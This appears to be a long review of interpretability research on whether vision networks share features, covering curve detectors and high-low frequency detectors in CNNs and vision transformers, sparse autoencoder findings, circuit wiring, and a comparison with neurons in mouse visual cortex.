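To measure how much of the neuron's activity is curve detection, the researchers preferred to weight each response by its strength. A simple count makes the neuron look like a poor curve detector, because weak responses vastly outnumber strong ones and few of the images that produce weak responses contain clear curves. If the neuron has activation $x$ with probability $p(x)$, that level of activation contributes $x\,p(x)$ to the neuron's average output. Suppose a neuron responds with strength 1 to ninety images without curves and with strength 30 to ten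 images with curves. Only 10% of the images it responds to contain curves, but those images account for 300 of the 390 units of response, or 77%.

For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together account for 55% of this measure. The researchers call the measure conservative and attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Going by the labels, however, 45% of the neuron's average output comes from images without a suitable curve. This evidence seems to support purity less well than the other claims, and the researchers conclude only that any second function would have to be rare.

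### Drawn curves and radial tuning curves

Photographs aren't labelled with the radius and orientation of every curve in them, so the researchers drew their own curves for systematic tests, a method they borrowed from neuroscience. Very simple drawings activated curve neurons strongly, with the best reaching up to 24 standard deviations above the neurons' average activation on the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

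The neurons also respond to curves with a wide range of radii. A straight edge is a curve of infinite radius, and the neurons respond partially to edges in a narrow band of orientations, so they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles. A neuron responded somewhat when either side of the angle lay along its preferred curve, and most strongly when the angle as a whole came closest to that curve. When the researchers rounded off the corner in stages, the peak response rose at each stage, which would not be expected from a detector of oriented lines.

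In the same experiments, a barely visible change in a drawing's orientation or curvature sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations. The researchers concluded that curve detectors are fragile, and they saw similar behaviour in the Gabor filters of the second layer. Curve detectors therefore generalise better across large changes, such as doubling the radius or swapping the colours, than across some very small ones.

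To test the family claim, the researchers took photographs that excite one curve detector, rotated them, and recorded the response of every neuron in the family. As one neuron's response fell, the next one's rose. A radial tuning curve shows the same kind of information on a circle, using curves drawn at every orientation. The angle on the plot shows the orientation of the drawn curve, and the distance from the centre shows how strongly a neuron responds, in standard deviations, so each neuron appears as a lobe.

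Each lobe points towards the orientation that activates its neuron most strongly, and a narrow lobe means the neuron is selective. A neuron with two lobes responds to two orientations. An empty sector covers orientations to which no neuron in the family responds. The plot needs all 360 degrees because a curve turned halfway round bulges in the opposite direction. A plot for line detectors would need only 180 degrees, since a straight line looks the same after a half turn.

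InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers, and these plots help to tell them apart:

| Layer | Curve neurons | Radial tuning |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Small curves, often several nested ones; also lines with short perpendicular strokes | One main lobe and a weak "echo" 180 degrees away |
| mixed3a | Curves much like those in 3b | Main lobe, still with an echo |
| mixed3b | The ten detectors described above | Clean lobes without echoes |
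| mixed4a | Curved parts of real objects | Sometimes several lobes |

One neuron in mixed4a seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the researchers consider it a detector of tilted circles. Someone who reports that another network "has curve detectors" may have found any of these four kinds.

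### Curve detectors in other convolutional networks

The Circuits researchers, who had examined many neurons, wrote that every vision model they had explored in detail contained curve-detecting neurons. However, the numbers above all come from InceptionV1, and several come from one neuron. The evidence for other CNNs is mostly the examples in *Zoom In*.

The researchers planned three articles on curves: one on how the neurons behave, one on their circuits and one comparing models. The second appeared as *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), which includes a version of the detectors with weights set by hand. The third, which would bear most directly on universality, is not in Distill's list of the articles in the thread.

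The time this work takes may be part of the reason. The researchers expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. They also say they understood the basics of these neurons at first glance, and that this is usually possible for a family of neurons. Recognising a family in a new network is therefore quick, but showing that it passes all four tests takes much longer. Most of the evidence from other CNNs consists of this quick recognition.

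A quirk of curve detectors makes the quick evidence somewhat more persuasive. They respond slightly more when short lines stick out from either side of the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers call this combing, and they observed it in many models, including some trained on Places365. If two networks had merely learned neurons that fire on round things, there would be no particular reason for both to have this quirk.

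The cause of combing is unknown. The networks may have learned it from images of modern objects such as spoked wheels and clocks with tick marks. It could help to detect fur. Or it could be a by-product of a convenient way to build a curve detector, in which case shared combing would suggest shared wiring. The researchers also mention an experiment on a neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex, where a method similar to feature visualisation produced a circle with lines protruding from it. They call this weak evidence, which is reasonable for a result from a single neuron.

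### The gaps in the family

The ten neurons in layer 3b do not quite cover all orientations. Their radial tuning curve has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, so strictly speaking they fail the family claim. The researchers partly explained this by pointing out that 3b also contains "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two very different orientations and help fill the gaps.

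This arrangement is strange if neurons are the natural units, because most orientations would have their own neuron while some of the others would share one. Superposition would explain it. Gorton's SAE split one of the double curve neurons (3b:359), and Gorton also looked for curve features in the gaps.

InceptionV1 divides layer 3b into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the known curve detectors are concentrated in the branch with 5-by-5 filters. Gorton trained an SAE on that branch, with eight times as many features as neurons. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet image, favoring positions where the layer responded strongly, and training ran through 5 billion activations in total. Gorton then tested the features with drawn curves, as the Circuits researchers had done with neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others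 filled several of the gaps in the orientations those neurons covered.

The family of curve detectors was therefore more complete than it appeared from a list of neurons. Such a list can miss features, so failing to find a neuron for some orientation is not good evidence that a network lacks the feature.

The same problem affects neurons that don't detect curves. The Circuits researchers could not categorise neuron 44 in InceptionV1's second layer. The SAE split it into features for brightness gradients in various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters (edge detectors that tolerate shifts in the edge's position). Another neuron, in 3b, responded to object boundaries, but more strongly when one side was fur. The SAE appears to split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. In a survey of neurons, neuron 44 would count as unexplained and the 3b neuron as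 a single feature.

A survey of SAE features can also be incomplete, because an SAE trained on only one branch will miss some features. Gorton originally assumed that each feature would sit in the branch whose filter size suited it best. Later SAEs trained on all of layer 3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5-by-5 branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the finding about the gaps still holds.

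Gorton also found that a widely available copy of InceptionV1, converted from one software library to another, handled a normalisation step slightly differently, which changed the model's behaviour significantly. Because of differences like this, two groups could easily report different features in nominally the same network.

### Sorting features by their symmetry

The Circuits researchers grouped neurons into families by inspection. They acknowledged that some families were probably real and others were mainly convenient. Gorton (2024) followed up in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* by looking for families in layer 3b with a more automatic method.

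The method starts with 32 versions of each image: sixteen rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and their mirror images. For a chosen point in the original, it finds the same point in every version and records the layer's activations there. It then trains a relative of the SAE, a group crosscoder, whose features depend only on the activations for the original image but have to reconstruct the activations for all 32 versions. Writing $a(I)$ for the activations on image $I$, and $gI$ for the image after transformation $g$, the model is

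$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W\,a(I) + c\big), \qquad a(gI) \approx D_g\, f + b_g \quad \text{for every } g$$

where $W$, $c$, $D_g$ and $b_g$ are learned. Each feature ends up with 32 directions, one for each version of the image. Together they describe how the layer's response changes as the thing that excites the feature turns or flips.

Comparing a feature's 32 directions with one another shows its symmetry. The directions for two rotations of a curve feature match only when the rotations differ by a full turn, while those for a line feature also match at half a turn. One would expect this from the shapes of curves and lines, but here it comes from the network's activations rather than from a person's description of the feature.

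To find families, Gorton measured the similarity of two features after turning or flipping one of them into the best possible alignment:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\ \cos\big(d_i,\ g(d_j)\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the list of all 32 directions for feature $i$, and $g$ rearranges the list. A two-dimensional map based on this score shows clusters that largely match the families the Circuits researchers had proposed. One cluster, of divots and corners, forms a spectrum from angular to curved.

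Gorton reports that the clusters are clearer than those from a standard SAE. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the map for the standard SAE uses ordinary cosine similarity, which does not align orientations. A score that ignores orientation will naturally place a left-facing curve beside a right-facing one. Such a score would less obviously separate curves from other shapes, so that part of the agreement is more informative. However, the study covers only one layer of one network, and Gorton chose the rotations and reflections. A family whose members differ in size would need different transformations.

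### Curve features in a vision transformer

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a direct test in ViTs in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They studied three models that share the basic ViT design but differ in training: a standard ViT trained on class labels, CLIP trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2 trained on images without labels.

Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on each model's residual stream, layer by layer, using ImageNet images. The SAEs keep only the $k$ most active features for each vector and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty to keep activity low. Kim and colleagues tried a range of values for $k$ and for the dictionary size, and accepted an SAE only if it explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

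In a blind comparison, both the researchers and sixteen outside participants rated SAE features as easier to interpret than raw neurons in every layer. The researchers also annotated 200 features per layer, 6,600 in all, which works out to eleven layers in each of the three models. They normally looked at the patches that most activated a feature as well as the whole images, because a feature in an early layer may respond to a single patch, which is hard to identify from the whole image.

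The annotation revealed curve features, and Kim and colleagues made a radial tuning curve for those in the second layer of the label-trained ViT. Each feature responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the circle. If this result holds, it extends the family claim to a network that has a very different architecture and was also not built to detect curves.

The number of curve features is harder to determine. Kim and colleagues give no count, and their categories don't provide one because "line" includes both straight and curved structures, according to the appendix of *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. The appendix gives one example of a curve feature each from DINOv2 and CLIP, with diagrams of the earlier features that feed into them. It reports no tuning curves for either model. Both models therefore seem to have at least one curve feature,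 but whether they have a full family is an open question.

### The ViT result and the four claims

Kim and colleagues tested the family claim more directly than the other three. They made images with a curve in each patch, varying the angle and the curvature. For each feature, they found the highest activation across all patches in all images with the same angle, and plotted it against the angle.

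This procedure provides limited evidence of generality. The images varied in curvature, but taking the maximum discards that information. A feature that responds to one tight curve and a feature that responds to many radii could produce the same plot. The plot also doesn't show how a feature would respond to a straight line, or to the same curve in another colour. The Circuits researchers checked all of these in InceptionV1.

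The maximum also leaves out position, which matters more in a ViT than in a CNN. Kim and colleagues describe a feature in the ViT's first layer that detects L-shaped corners. It fires when the corner fits neatly within the patch grid, but not when the same corner falls across several patches. A CNN applies its curve detector at closely spaced positions, so it has no comparable blind spots. If the ViT's curve features behave like its corner feature, shifting a photograph by a few pixels could switch them off.

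The evidence on whether curves themselves cause the feature to respond is mixed. A drawn curve contains little besides the curve, so a strong response to one is evidence against the feature only detecting something that accompanies curves in photographs. Kim and colleagues did not use feature visualisation, citing earlier work that found it less effective, and its results less interpretable, for ViTs. They did trace the earlier features that contribute to a curve feature, which gives some evidence about what causes it to respond as well as how it is wired.

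Purity remains largely untested. The annotators had a category for polysemantic features, so they would probably have noticed a feature with two equally strong meanings. But they worked from the images and patches that activated each feature most strongly. The difficult cases for 3b:379 were the weak responses, which is why the Circuits researchers sampled crops from every level of activation. The SAE makes this kind of test harder because it sets a weakly active feature to zero whenever $k$ others are stronger. The same rule could make the radial tuning curve look neater than the ViT's underlying response, because when a curve lies between the orientations of two features, the stronger feature may displace the weaker one from the top $k$.

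There is also a difference of scale. Over the 16-pixel width of a ViT patch, an arc with the 60-pixel radius that InceptionV1's detectors prefer departs from a straight line by

$$60 - \sqrt{60^2 - 8^2} \approx 0.54 \text{ pixels}$$

and by only about one pixel along the patch's diagonal. A curve drawn inside a single patch must therefore be much tighter than this to look curved at all. By the second layer, attention has had a chance to bring in information from neighbouring patches, so the ViT could in principle detect larger curves too. But the test images put a separate curve in each patch and did not check for that. The closest counterparts in InceptionV1 may be the small curve detectors of conv2d2 rather than the ten neurons in 3b.

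A more basic doubt is that some of the curve features might reflect the SAE and the photographs more than anything the ViT computes. Sparse coding finds edge filters in photographs without any neural network. In the earliest layers of a ViT, the vector for a patch may still be close to a rearranged copy of its pixels, and an SAE trained on such vectors does something similar to sparse coding. Comparing SAE features with raw neurons doesn't settle this, since the neurons never go through an SAE.

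Researchers could train the same kind of SAE on raw image patches and on a ViT with random weights. If neither produced a comparable family of curves, the family in the trained ViT would be much better evidence for universality. Kim and colleagues say they will release their SAE weights and all their annotations, which would let others test the ViT's curve features in the same ways as 3b:379.

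## High-low frequency detectors, from convolutional networks to mouse visual cortex

Nobody was very surprised to find curve detectors, because neuroscientists had already reported curve-selective cells in animals, and it is easy to guess how a network could build a curve detector from edge detectors. This makes curves a weaker test of universality, since someone who looks for them in a new network knows what to expect and may accept a loose match.

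High-low frequency detectors are a harder test of universality. The name refers to spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance, so fine texture has a high frequency and a blurred background has a low one. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) write in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that they came across the feature while cataloguing the early layers of InceptionV1 and would not have expected it beforehand. That makes the original discovery less likely to be wishful thinking, but the same isn't true of later findings, because once they knew about the feature they could look for it elsewhere.

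### Fifteen neurons in InceptionV1

The family consists of fifteen of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, the layer before the one with the ten curve detectors. Feature visualisation produced images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, even when the researchers rewarded variety among the images. In photographs, the neurons often fire where a sharp, textured object stands in front of a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird. They also fire for the text of a watermark and the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen. Schubert and colleagues distinguish them from boundary detectors because they can respond to a change of frequency where there is no object boundary.

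A sharp object usually differs from its background in colour and brightness as well as frequency, so photographs alone can't show that the detectors respond to the difference in frequency. The researchers therefore generated artificial images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other. They varied the orientation of the whole image and the ratio between the two frequencies. They varied the ratio because they did not know how large the difference in frequency had to be, and this also let them check whether the effect of orientation held at more than one ratio.

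Each of the fifteen neurons responded clearly to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered all 360 degrees. As with curves, the full circle is needed because a half turn swaps the fine and coarse sides.

These tests are less thorough than the ones on curve detector 3b:379, which included hand-labelling 800 crops from every level of activation. Schubert and colleagues report nothing comparable, so they could have missed a second kind of stimulus that activates the detectors more weakly. The count of fifteen detectors may also be too low, because Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1, including mixed3a, and found interpretable features that are not visible as single neurons.

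The next layer, mixed3b, uses the high-low frequency detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Schubert and colleagues ranked its neurons by the total strength of their weights from the fifteen detectors, and eight of the top twenty help to detect boundaries. These neurons often respond to a boundary regardless of which side has the higher frequency. A detector of vertical boundaries, for example, receives strong positive weights from detectors of both left-to-right and right-to-left transitions. Negative weights can also help a later neuron detect that a region continues without a break.

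### Counterparts in other convolutional networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. These were individual neurons, not weighted combinations chosen to imitate the InceptionV1 detectors, which would be much easier to produce. They report that each network's family of detectors covers all orientations, although the exact orientations vary. They show tuning curves only for InceptionV1.

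The detectors also appear at similar depths. Measured as a layer's index divided by the total number of layers, their depth is 29% in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and 33% in InceptionV1 and InceptionV4. This agreement is suggestive but less precise than it looks, because AlexNet has only eight layers with weights. Finding the detectors one layer earlier or later would change its figure by twelve points or more.

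The evidence is weaker for a network trained on different data. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, Schubert and colleagues found candidate detectors, which they call approximate, for three orientations. They expect the detectors to form in networks trained on most practical datasets but can imagine an artificial dataset that would not produce them.

ImageNet and Places both consist of photographs, and photographers often blur the background on purpose, so all of these networks might have learned the same feature from this habit. Training a CNN on pictures in which everything is in focus would test this explanation, but Schubert and colleagues report no such experiment. Another test is to look for the feature in an animal that never learned from photographs.

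### Why a match in an animal would count for so much

In 2020, Olah and colleagues argued that a biological match for a network's feature could be extremely strong evidence for universality, and they mentioned high-low frequency detectors as the candidate. The argument depends on how little a brain and a CNN have in common. Two CNNs trained on ImageNet share an architecture, a training method and a set of pictures, and any of these could explain a shared feature. A mouse shares none of these with InceptionV1, and the two have in common roughly only the structure of the visual world and the usefulness of separating objects from their surroundings, which are the causes that would make a feature universal.

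But the evidence is as strong as Olah and colleagues suggest only if the prediction is specific, biologists did not already know about the feature, and the match is close.

### Varied exciting images for mouse neurons

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found a similar structure while studying the more general question of how an image can change without reducing a neuron's response. The classic example of such tolerance is the complex cell of V1, which responds to stripes of one orientation wherever the light and dark bars fall. Earlier studies had mostly tested for tolerance with stripes or familiar objects, so they could find only the kinds that researchers had already thought of.

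On the first day of an experiment, the researchers showed an awake mouse 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, for half a second each, while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of V1 neurons. Overnight they trained a small CNN to predict each neuron's response to any image. On photographs held back from training, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, after adjusting for noise in the recordings.

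They then used this model to generate images. For each neuron they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the predicted response was as high as possible. This is the same procedure as feature visualisation, and it gives the neuron's best image. Next, they made twenty noisy copies of the best image and changed them to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\,0\right)-\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(I_i,I_j)$$

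Here $n$ is 20, $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\text{best}}$ is the predicted response to the best image, and $d$ is the pixel-wise distance between two images. The first term penalises any image predicted to excite the neuron less than 85% as much as the best one. The second increases the distance between the two most similar images. The resulting images differ as much as possible while still exciting the neuron.

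The researchers analysed such sets for 10,228 neurons from 14 mice. Some neurons behaved like simple cells, with twenty nearly identical images, and a few behaved like complex cells. For many others, one part of the image stayed the same across the set, while the other part looked like different crops of the same texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

The images were then shown to the same neurons in the living animals. Across 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat below the 85% that the model predicted. Control images made by changing the best image in random directions reached only 55% of the response to the varied images, even though they were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel. Control photographs of natural scenes that were similarly close reached 63%.

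To test the two-part description, Ding and colleagues built images from it:

$$I = m_V\,T + m_F\,B$$

$B$ is the best image, $T$ is a random piece of a texture optimised for the neuron, and the masks $m_V$ and $m_F$ divide the receptive field into a variable part and a fixed part. For comparison, they made images in which a texture filled the whole receptive field, as expected for a cell that tolerates shifts everywhere. In living mice, the two-part images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while the full-texture images produced 31%.

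Both parts contribute to the response, the variable part more than the fixed part. Blanking the fixed part of the best image reduced the response to 74%, and blanking the variable part reduced it to 33%. In the two-part images, filling the fixed part with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55%, so a wrong pattern there may reduce the response more than a blank does.

These figures mostly describe neurons with a high tolerance for change. In nine of the 14 mice, the researchers chose neurons for live testing from the more tolerant half of those with above-average tolerance for their size. They tested randomly chosen neurons in the other five mice and report that the findings held more generally.

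### How close the match is

In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, the variable part had a higher spatial frequency than the other part in 76.5% of cases. This difference in frequency is the link to high-low frequency detectors.

Ding and colleagues then tested the model on pictures of birds in which they had replaced the bird and the background with stripes. The model predicted that 99.1% of the neurons would respond most to an image containing a boundary. The two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of the neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells responded best to a single pattern of stripes with no boundary.

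Ding and colleagues write that this arrangement closely parallels high-low frequency detectors. They suggest that it "may be a common feature shared between biological and artificial visual systems" for detecting boundaries.

| | InceptionV1, layer mixed3a | Mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency side | Fine pattern | A particular texture, which may shift |
| Low-frequency side | Coarse or smooth pattern | A particular pattern in a fixed position |
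| Orientations | The family covers the full circle | Not reported |
| How common | 15 of 256 neurons | The frequency difference appears in about three quarters of neurons sampled |
| Role in finding boundaries | Strong weights to boundary detectors in the next layer | Predicted by the model from pictures of birds |

Mouse cells and InceptionV1's detectors differ most on the low-frequency side, which in a mouse cell contains a specific pattern that has to stay in place. InceptionV1 builds its detectors from components that respond to high or low frequency in general, almost regardless of orientation, so both sides probably tolerate a shift. Ding and colleagues tried a description in which both parts could shift, which might fit the InceptionV1 detectors, but it produced less effective images for the mouse neurons.

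Ding and colleagues adapted their method from earlier work on artificial networks, so it would be easy to generate twenty varied images for each of the fifteen neurons in mixed3a and see whether one side stays fixed.

The two systems also differ in how common the property is. In InceptionV1, a small family of units specialises in frequency contrast, while most neighbouring units do other things. In the mouse, most of the sampled neurons tend to show the difference in frequency, and their tolerance for change varies continuously. The two systems therefore seem more likely to use the same cue than to share a cell type.

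### Whether the model put the feature there

The resemblance could come from the CNN used to design the images for the mouse neurons, since CNNs tend to form high-low frequency detectors.

The tests in living mice are good evidence that the two-part structure comes from the neurons rather than the model. The same model helped design both the one-part and the two-part images, but the mouse neurons responded strongly only to the two-part ones. In *How mice see* (2026), the University of Göttingen's press release about the study, co-author Alexander Ecker says, "The predicted best images are not fantasies of our AI model."

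Simulated cells offer further evidence that the CNN does not impose a two-part structure on everything. Ding and colleagues generated noisy responses from artificial simple and complex cells, trained the same kind of CNN on them, and ran the same procedure for making images. The images showed the expected striped patches rather than a two-part structure.

They also repeated the procedure with a different model architecture and got similar images for the same neurons. This is useful but weaker evidence, since the second model is also a neural network and they measured the similarity with a model too. Another experiment used a model that combines convolution with attention and was trained on responses to films. Its varied images produced 80% of the response to the best image in three further mice, but they still made those images with a CNN, which they had trained on the film model's predictions.

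The objection is stronger against the frequency result, on which the parallel with InceptionV1 depends. The preference for boundaries between frequencies is a prediction of the model. The study did not vary the frequency of one part of an image while recording from a living mouse, which would be the direct counterpart of Schubert and colleagues' tests with synthetic images. The recordings support the preference indirectly, because most of the successful two-part images probably had a difference in frequency between their parts.

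### How strong the confirmation is

This is good evidence that a similar feature exists in a mouse, but it falls short of the case that Olah and colleagues described. They named the feature six years before the study appeared, so the match is harder to dismiss as a coincidence picked afterwards from a long list of features. However, the suggestion that brains might contain it came from neuroscientists who had seen the artificial detectors, and it did not specify an animal, a brain area or how close the match should be.

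Ding and colleagues also did not set out to test the prediction. This helps because they didn't design their search to find frequency contrast, but it also means they judged the resemblance after seeing the result, with no agreed standard for a match. The two projects were not entirely separate either. Sophia Sanborn, one of the mouse study's 31 authors, is among the people Olah and colleagues thanked for discussing connections with neuroscience.

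The cue was already known in biology. Ding and colleagues cite research from 1986 showing that people use differences in spatial frequency to tell objects from backgrounds, and often see the finer region as the object. The new finding is the two-part organisation of single neurons.

The study provides little evidence about whether the circuits match. Ding and colleagues used a separate map of connections between mouse neurons to compare 706 connected pairs with nearby unconnected pairs. On average, the receiving neuron tolerated more change than the sending one, and the increase was slightly greater in connected pairs (0.16 against 0.14 on their index). This fits the idea that tolerant cells build their responses from those of less tolerant ones, but the map covers only 19 sending neurons and does not show cells combining a high-frequency input with a low-frequency one.

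### Vision transformers

No one appears to have published a dedicated search for high-low frequency detectors in ViTs. The closest work is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which annotates 200 SAE features in each layer of three models. It lists edges, curves and low-frequency textures among the features that ViTs share with CNNs, but includes dedicated tests only for curves and for features that respond to position.

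An annotation effort of this size could easily miss high-low frequency detectors. Feature numbers in one layer of the label-trained ViT run past 2,700. If an early layer had 2,700 features, including fifteen of these detectors, a random sample of 200 would contain none of them about a third of the time. An annotator who saw one might also label it as an edge or texture feature, since few people would think of the right description unprompted.

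High-low frequency detectors might have more trouble forming in vision transformers than in convolutional networks, because they need fine texture on one side. *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (2025) cites several studies in which self-attention mainly captured low frequencies, while convolution showed the opposite trend. *Beyond Compression* (2026) describes an argument that attention gradually removes high frequencies as depth increases.

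But attention mixes information between patches, so it mainly smooths differences from one patch to the next. Fine texture inside a 16-pixel patch can remain as a pattern in that patch's vector. An early MLP could use that pattern to tell fine patches from coarse ones, and attention could then compare neighbours. The boundary between fine and coarse might be harder to locate, especially when it runs through the middle of a patch. A fair search would therefore repeat the InceptionV1 test on a ViT's SAE features, varying the boundary's position on the patch grid as well as orientation and frequency ratio.

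## Whether the wiring behind the features recurs

Two networks can both contain curve detectors but build them differently. Olah and colleagues therefore set a separate standard for universal circuits, which requires the same weight structure between matching features across several layers of multiple models.

One might expect the wiring to follow from the features, since two networks with the same features in adjacent layers have the same inputs to work with and the same outputs to produce. But the inputs are often redundant. Suppose a curve detector computes

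$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1\,\ell + w_2\,c)$$

where $\ell$ is the response of a line detector at some point on the arc and $c$ is the response of a small-curve detector at the same point. If both respond about equally to most curves in photographs, the weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ all produce nearly the same curve detector. Training could settle on any of them, so matching features leave the wiring open.

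### The curve circuit in InceptionV1

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues focused on the weights from the simpler curve detectors. When an early detector has a similar orientation to the later one, its positive weights follow the later detector's curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later detector therefore adds up evidence for a short tangent curve at each point along its own curve. If the early detector's orientation is slightly off, its positive weights are often stronger towards the end of the curve that better matches its orientation.

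Inhibition from early detectors of the opposite orientation probably explains why the radial tuning curves in mixed3b lack the weak "echo" at 180 degrees that the earlier layers show. Suppose each early detector responds with strength 1 to its own curve and 0.3 to the opposite one, and a later detector has a weight of +1 from the early detector of the same orientation and −1 from the opposite one. The later detector's own curve then produces an input of $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, while the opposite curve produces $0.3 - 1 = -0.7$, which the ReLU turns into zero.

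An equation can express how the weights rotate across the family. Let $W_{\alpha\beta}(p)$ be the weight from an early detector of orientation $\alpha$, at position $p$ in the 5-by-5 grid, to a later detector of orientation $\beta$. If $R_\varphi$ is a rotation by the angle $\varphi$, then approximately

$$W_{\alpha+\varphi,\,\beta+\varphi}(R_\varphi\,p) = W_{\alpha\beta}(p)$$

The weights of one later detector therefore predict those of the other nine, although the equation can't hold exactly on a square grid. The detectors also have a long tail of smaller connections to other features, many of which Olah and colleagues did not understand.

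### A copy with weights set by hand

To test their account, the researchers built a curve-detecting network by setting every weight by hand from their understanding of the algorithm, without copying the trained weights. The design goes from Gabor filters to rough lines, then to clean lines and small curves, and finally to full curves. It has around 50,000 weights, but a few rules can specify them because each family repeats one pattern at different angles.

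*Curve Circuits* reports that, on drawn curves, its hand-built neurons approximate the responses of InceptionV1's learned neurons across a range of radii and orientations. The match is looser outside this test because the hand-built neurons lack the learned neurons' tolerance for changes in colour and texture. Some of the small weights in InceptionV1 may provide that tolerance.

The copy is good evidence that the researchers had understood the main algorithm. It is weaker evidence about universality, since a design can work without other trained networks using it. In one respect it counts against inferring wiring from tuning, because the copy and InceptionV1 respond similarly to drawn curves although their individual weights differ. They share a design only because the researchers took it from InceptionV1.

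There is little evidence about how shape detectors are wired in a second CNN. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues described a circle detector assembled from curves. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examines a neuron in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer that appears to detect concentric circles. The method removes connections while preserving the neuron's responses to a chosen set of images, then compares the subcircuits that remain for different sets. The subcircuits for different corner angles were separable, which fits the idea that AlexNet also assembles shapes from parts with particular orientations. However, the paper does not compare the weights of the two networks.

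Olah and colleagues also report that certain abstract wiring patterns, which they call motifs, appear repeatedly in InceptionV1 and other models. One motif is equivariance. Another is "unioning over cases". For example, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines the two into neurons that respond to either. Motifs could recur even if no particular circuit did, much as two programs can both use loops without computing the same thing.

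### High and low frequency factors

High-low frequency detectors provide the best comparison of wiring between CNNs. A network could plausibly build one in at least two ways. It could start with features that already respond to a texture boundary in some orientation, or it could take general detectors of fine and coarse texture, which have no preferred orientation, and place them on opposite sides of the receptive field.

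The weights support the second design. Most of the strong weights into one detector in mixed3a come from two groups of neurons. One group excites the detector on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the same two groups provide input to every detector in the family, in different spatial arrangements.

To check that the groups were real, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few patterns. Each row of the table holds the weights into one detector $n$ at one position $p$, and each column belongs to an input neuron $c$. With two patterns $H$ and $L$, the approximation is

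$$W_{(n,p),\,c} \approx s_{(n,p)}\,H_c + t_{(n,p)}\,L_c, \qquad H_c \ge 0,\; L_c \ge 0$$

$H$ and $L$ measure how much each input neuron belongs to each group. The numbers $s$ and $t$ measure how strongly each group excites or inhibits the detector at that position. The researchers call the method one-sided because $s$ and $t$ can be negative.

For a small example, take two neurons that respond to fine texture ($F_1$, $F_2$), two that respond to coarse texture ($C_1$, $C_2$), and two detectors with opposite orientations:

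| | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | $C_1$ | $C_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-left detector, left side | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Fine-left detector, right side | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-right detector, left side | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-right detector, right side | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The patterns $H = (2, 1, 0, 0)$ and $L = (0, 0, 2, 1)$ reproduce the table exactly. The first row is $H - L$ and the second is $L - H$. $H$ stands for "fine" and $L$ for "coarse", and the two detectors differ only in the signs they give these patterns.

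In InceptionV1, images optimised to excite the two patterns showed generic fine texture for one and generic coarse texture for the other. Schubert and colleagues then tested both on artificial textures of varying frequency and rotation. The responses varied with frequency but little with orientation, as the second design requires. One input neuron provided a further check because it already detects texture contrast in a particular direction. If the network used that neuron's orientation, the weights from the neuron to the detector it feeds should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, they look like the weights from an ordinary fine-texture neuron.

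Schubert and colleagues ran the same factorisation on AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. Each network had one clear high-frequency and one clear low-frequency pattern, and their spatial weights were nearly mirror images of each other.

The mirror images are less informative than they look, because any detector built on a single contrast would produce them. In the example, every row is a multiple of the single list $(2, 1, -2, -1)$. NMF patterns cannot contain negative numbers, so NMF has to split that list into two patterns, and their spatial weights are automatically opposite. The informative findings are that one contrast captures the main structure of the weights for a whole family, and that the contrast is between fine and coarse texture in every network.

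InceptionV1's architecture might have contributed to this result. Between the two layers, the network passes its activations through a small number of intermediate neurons, which is similar to what the factorisation does. The analysis also multiplies the weights of these two steps together, ignoring the ReLU between them. However, Schubert and colleagues found similar patterns in other models without this bottleneck, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

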